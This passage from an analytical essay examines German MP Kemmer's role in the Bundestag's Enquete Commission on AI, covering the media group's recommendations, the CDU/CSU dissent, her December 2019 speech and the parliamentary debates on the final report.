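The group justified this demand for findability with net neutrality and non-discrimination, but these principles only partly support it. They support it if findability means that a platform may not hide a newspaper's articles. Ranking quality media above other content would instead favour some media over others, and someone would have to decide which media qualify. The summary allows either reading. The problem is most acute with voice assistants, which usually give one answer where a search engine gives a list. The group asked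 manufacturers of voice assistants to develop ways of preserving media diversity.

Supervision would fall largely to the media authorities of the German states, since the states regulate broadcasting. The states' new media treaty was the first to cover search engines and social networks, and required them to disclose the criteria they use to select and present content. The group considered these duties only a beginning. It found that the state media authorities lacked expertise and needed modernizing, and that the rules against media concentration had not kept up with the market. It also looked at approaches abroad, such as a British proposal for a "duty of care", under which an independent regulator would hold platforms responsible for harm to society even where the content was legal.

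The members explicitly agreed on media literacy. People of all ages should learn how recommender systems and voice assistants work and what their benefits and risks are. Schools should teach pupils in all subjects to question sources and use several, and the state should fund courses for older people. This advice fits the Ulm study well because it addresses reliance on a single source. The group also listed a lack of technical understanding of AI among lawmakers, governments and administrations as one of Germany's weaknesses.

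### The digital tax and the dissent that Kemmer signed

The group argued that users pay for much of the seemingly free internet with their data, which platforms use to sell advertising. Recommender systems strengthen the platforms' position in the media markets even when the platforms offer no content of their own. To preserve media diversity, the September summary favoured changes to competition law and, "where appropriate", a digital tax. The final report is firmer, calling a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social media a useful instrument alongside competition law.

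Members of the CDU/CSU group dissented, and Kemmer is listed first among the signatories. In a footnote to the executive summary, the Bundestag says they objected to the chapter on people and society and to the media group's recommendations on media markets. The digital tax appears in both, so they were very probably objecting to that. The footnote does not give their reasons, so they may have opposed any such tax or only this one.

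Of the media group's members, only Kemmer and Durz signed. Kemmer's signature is the only evidence of her position on the group's work.

### The criticism in Jungle World

In November 2020, Hoffmann concluded that the commission had found no convincing answers to the questions that AI raises for journalism, and that none of its project groups had developed concrete measures. The second claim goes too far, because the group on AI and media recommended a label modelled on the rule for stock market reports, a limit on the data used for microtargeting, and a ban on most automatic deletion. Hoffmann notes that German media mostly did not label machine-written texts, but does not mention that the group had recommended such labels.

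The criticism is much stronger on money. As Hoffmann points out, the group did not work out the details of its digital tax. It set no rate and did not explain whether the revenue would go to journalism or whether the tax was meant to make the platforms' advertising less competitive. Unless it does one of these, a tax on platforms does little for media diversity. Labels and guidelines do not fund reporters, although the group had named cost pressure as a main threat to good reporting.

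Hoffmann also regretted that the commission could not agree on the SPD's proposal for an "algorithm TÜV", a testing body named after the organizations that inspect German cars. It would have checked software for discrimination, for example in decisions on loans and job applications. All parliamentary groups approved the final report except Die Linke, which abstained. Sitte, the party's full member in the media group, explained that the report defined Europe's own AI development only through competition with the United States and China.

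## Kemmer's public statements while the commission was running

Few of Kemmer's statements on AI from these two years are easy to find. The fullest is a short speech to the Bundestag on 20 December 2019. On other occasions, colleagues spoke for the CDU/CSU group, or the surviving documents do not record what she said.

Kemmer did not speak when the Bundestag debated the founding of the commission on 28 June 2018. The table of contents of the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Stenografischer Bericht, 42. Sitzung* (2018), lists Nadine Schön, Tankred Schipanski, Hansjörg Durz and Andreas Steier as the speakers for CDU/CSU. The Bundestag debated the government's national AI strategy about three months after the cabinet adopted it, according to a statement Bitkom issued that day. It is unclear whether Kemmer took part.

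### The SPD's complaint at half-time

On 19 December 2019 the commission published short versions of the first three project groups' provisional results. Röspel, the SPD's Obmann, used the occasion to criticize some of its members. He wrote in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019) that the commission's task was to show that AI can bring more opportunities than risks, and that not all members had always understood it that way. He said this had to change in the coming year because the subject was too important for "political games and indiscretions". The word "indiscretions" suggests that someone had leaked confidential information, but Röspel gave no example and named no person or parliamentary group.

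Nothing connects the complaint with Kemmer. Röspel agreed with much of what she told the Bundestag the next morning about the need to stress opportunities, but he differed in what he wanted from them. For the SPD, the added value of AI had to be social, and it was to be achieved through co-determination at work, transparency and training. He cited a government estimate that 1.8 million jobs would disappear in the coming years while AI created 2.3 million new ones.

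### Kemmer's speech of 20 December 2019

The Bundestag set aside an hour to debate the interim results. Kemmer spoke third, after Röspel and Cotar, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 138. Sitzung* (2019). She began by saying that some people believe AI can improve their lives, while others warn of lost jobs and fear for humans' power to decide. She said that she and her parliamentary group were not among the *Bedenkenträger*, a mildly mocking German word for people who always have misgivings, and that they saw the opportunities and did not want to talk them to death. She did not return to the fear about decision-making, and on jobs she added only that people already in work would need more continuing education.

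Kemmer argued mainly for speed. "The world is not waiting for us," she said, naming the United States, China and South Korea as countries that were spending billions. Röspel had opened the debate by contrasting China's use of AI for state surveillance with the almost complete lack of rules in the United States. Kemmer raised neither issue and treated both countries as better-funded competitors. She supported an independent, sustainable European path and called "AI made in Europe" a promising brand, drawing applause from members of the SPD. But she repeated her project group's warning that Europe could not be a pioneer without the technology and business models to match.

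Kemmer highlighted her project group's recommendations to support start-ups and mid-sized firms, to transfer research into practice faster, and to win public acceptance through measures such as quality seals and school lessons about algorithms. As an example of successful transfer, she cited the University of Ulm, where researchers were working with companies on self-driving cars. She had recently visited the university with Ralph Brinkhaus, the chair of the CDU/CSU group.

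Kemmer spoke only briefly about data, saying that there would be no success without training on large amounts of it. Cotar, who spoke just before her, had demanded a revision of the GDPR, but Kemmer did not mention that law or propose loosening any particular rule. This was consistent with her project group's decision to wait for the European Commission's review.

Kemmer was sharper about the general attitude to risk. She said that if every potential risk and possible error of an AI system became a brake, there would be no innovation and Germany would fall behind. Addressing above all "the left side" of the house, she said, "This way of thinking is a dead end for progress in our country." The record shows applause from her own group and from Mario Brandenburg of the FDP, but none from the SPD, her group's coalition partner.

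Kemmer told the story of Carl Benz, who patented his motor car in 1886 and met sceptics who preferred the safety of the horse and cart. The car stayed in the workshop until his wife Bertha drove it from Mannheim to Pforzheim with their sons in the summer of 1888. Kemmer concluded that Germany needed courage and less hesitation, and asked the other members to "dare more AI" with her. The German phrase, *mehr KI wagen*, plays on Willy Brandt's 1969 promise to dare more democracy.

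The story illustrates why people should be allowed to try things out, but it is a poor guide to how they should do it. Driving on public roads with children on board is almost the opposite of the controlled experiments that Kemmer's project group had recommended. The story also shows only that the sceptics were wrong about one invention, which people remember because it succeeded.

Kemmer said that lawmakers must now quickly discuss "smart legal and ethical standards". She did not explain what these standards should contain or name any use of AI that she would forbid.

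### The replies to Kemmer

Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke did name such uses. She wanted a model of risk classes to draw "red lines" wherever a wrong decision by a learning system could do unacceptable harm to people or society. In her view, biometric face recognition in public places and autonomous weapons had already crossed them. She did not mention Kemmer, but her position shows a gap in Kemmer's argument. Kemmer had warned against letting every possible error stop a technology, but Domscheit-Berg wanted bans only for the worst errors, so the two positions are compatible.

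Dieter Janecek of the Greens replied to Kemmer by name. He said that if she said "dare more AI", people would naturally wonder what she meant, and he asked whether she wanted to dare Chinese AI, "the total surveillance state". Kemmer called out "European!" Janecek then proposed Swedish AI as the alternative, meaning a social and ecological use of technology, and said they could agree on that. He later described the European model as social, ecological, sustainable and protective of citizens' freedoms. Kemmer's answer rejected the Chinese model but did not make clear how much of Janecek's description she accepted.

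Brandenburg's views were closest to Kemmer's. He praised the economy group's recommendations, in particular regulatory sandboxes and a fund of funds, and complained that backward-looking disputes had taken up much of the commission's time. He objected to a sentence in one of the reports that gave people a right to decide against AI applications. He said the sentence might be correct but subtly stoked fears, and that the text contained no matching right to use AI. Kolbe answered that patients would accept AI in nursing only if they were also allowed to refuse it. This is a better argument for such a right than Brandenburg acknowledged. It also bears on Kemmer's wish for public acceptance, since the freedom to refuse AI may do more for acceptance than seals and school lessons.

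Domscheit-Berg also criticized how the commission worked. Its project groups had met only behind closed doors, and she called it absurd that visitors had to keep leaving the full commission's sessions for the closed parts. The majority had rejected her group's motions to publish the three partial reports. Röspel defended the rejection, calling out that the reports were not finished. Kemmer did not discuss transparency in her speech.

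Outside parliament, Bitkom (2019) shared Kemmer's impatience. Its president, Achim Berg, wanted the government to start on the proposals the next day, beginning with those on health data, and said that accelerators were at least as important as advisers. Bitkom was not neutral, because Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, sat on the commission as one of the CDU/CSU group's experts.

### The presentation of 28 September 2020

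The commission presented its results to the public in the Paul-Löbe-Haus, a parliamentary building in Berlin. The Bundestag broadcast the event live and let viewers send in questions online. A Bundestag (2020) photograph taken at 14:56 shows Kemmer on the podium with Brandenburg, Petra Sitte of Die Linke and the moderator, Nadine Kreutzer, so she took part in the closing assessments as planned. The programme and the photograph's caption do not record what she said, but she can only have spoken briefly, since three speakers shared a quarter of an hour.

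Andreas Steier, another CDU member, described on his website how the group saw the results. He wrote that the CDU and CSU wanted opportunities and safety in equal measure, and that AI must serve people rather than the reverse. He had concluded from the project group on health that people readily accept systems that support them, but that protecting their data is an enormously important condition. He also cited a new Bitkom survey in which 68 percent of respondents saw AI mainly as an opportunity, up from 48 percent three years earlier. His statement can't be taken as Kemmer's view, and he gave safety more weight than she had in December.

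### The handover of the report

The commission handed its final report to Bundestag president Schäuble on 28 October 2020. In the SPD parliamentary group's statement that day, Röspel listed his group's achievements as recommendations for more research on AI's effects on the labour market, a debate about the future of social insurance, and stronger co-determination in companies. He also thought the commission had helped make the discussion more factual, since AI was in the end "the next stage of digitalization".

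Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a "mammoth work" that would remain useful as a reference, but Berg wanted to go further on data. He argued that data were too valuable to leave unused, and that the ideal of using as little as possible should be replaced by making data available. He said calls for a separate law on AI went "completely in the wrong direction". He wanted laws to be neutral towards technology and, where AI was used in high-risk fields, to build on each sector's existing rules. The commission had also recommended building on existing sector rules.

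### The debate of 5 November 2020

Kemmer was not among the fifteen speakers when the Bundestag debated the final report a week later. Schön, Stefan Sauer, Durz and Marc Biadacz spoke for CDU/CSU. Three speakers mentioned her, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020). Kolbe sent greetings to Kemmer, the CDU/CSU's Obfrau, who had "just gone on maternity leave", and thanked her for the collaboration. Schön said that Kemmer had done great work and that Brinkhaus had since appointed her the group's representative for AI, a sign that the group would continue with the subject. Sauer also welcomed the appointment. None of them described a position Kemmer had taken in the commission.

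Schön described the group's approach as oriented towards opportunities. The European Union had proposed an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust", and CDU/CSU wanted to add an ecosystem of agility, with spaces for experiments. On data, she wanted to move "away from data minimization towards data care", with data pools and data trustees. Data minimization is the GDPR principle that an organization may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Schön said the group had argued for this openness in its dissenting opinion. Kemmer signed the dissent on data, so Schön's speech is a useful guide to a position Kemmer had formally supported, though the wording was Schön's.

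The SPD openly disagreed with its coalition partner on this. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre said she had been astonished to read dissenting opinions proposing to strike out data minimization or purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not simply be used for another. The GDPR, she said, "does not protect data, it protects people". She did not say whose dissents she meant, but Schön was among those who had just spoken against data minimization. Learning systems often improve with more data, and researchers may discover a use for data only after collecting them, but both principles limit the harm if someone misuses or steals the data. Schön insisted that personal rights would remain protected, but she did not explain what "data care" would require of a company.

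Regulation divided the coalition too. Schön opposed finely graded risk classes and wanted rules to depend on the context in which people use an AI system. Sauer warned that too many rules would weaken competitiveness. Korkmaz-Emre wanted several levels of regulation according to the specific risk, since an Instagram filter is not an autonomous weapon. She proposed working out the right requirements step by step from evidence, and obliging users of such systems to disclose them. Schön and Korkmaz-Emre were closer than they sounded, because both based rules on how a system is used rather than on its technology. They differed over whether the law should set general levels for all sectors. Brandenburg compared Germany to the last runner in a race who demands a speed limit for the others, and rejected any regulation in advance for the time being.

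Durz wanted researchers to have access to social networks' data and said the coalition would try to include this in the reform of the Network Enforcement Act. He also presented the pending competition law amendment as a response to the report and called for labels on AI-generated news texts. Biadacz called AI a huge opportunity for the labour market and said it would also create jobs for people without a degree.

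Sitte made the most fundamental objection, saying that Die Linke had wanted to balance the common good and economic interests but the majority had followed the logic of competition between business locations. She also found the recommendation on autonomous weapons too vague. The report used the term *Ächtung*, which is common in international negotiations and means outlawing or condemning, whereas Die Linke wanted the government to demand an immediate ban. She also said the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half, until results were already available. Die Linke was the only group that had abstained, but Brandenburg and Anna Christmann of the Greens also regretted how little or how late citizens had taken part.

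Danyal Bayaz of the Greens partly agreed with what Kemmer had argued the year before. He said that anyone who wanted to be a champion in AI ethics also had to be a champion in applying AI. But he objected to treating the United States and China as equally distant from Europe, and wanted to develop AI with the Americans because they shared values such as democracy and human rights. Peter Felser of the AfD called the report the lowest common denominator and warned that Europe was a "digital colony", dependent on American companies and Chinese networks.

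All four CDU/CSU speakers praised the report, and three of them criticized Die Linke for abstaining. Sauer said the commission had "lost" both Die Linke and the AfD, although Felser had just told the Bundestag that the AfD had voted for the report. The groups had already voted in the commission and nobody had tabled a motion, so Schäuble closed the debate without a vote. The Bundestag took note of the report.
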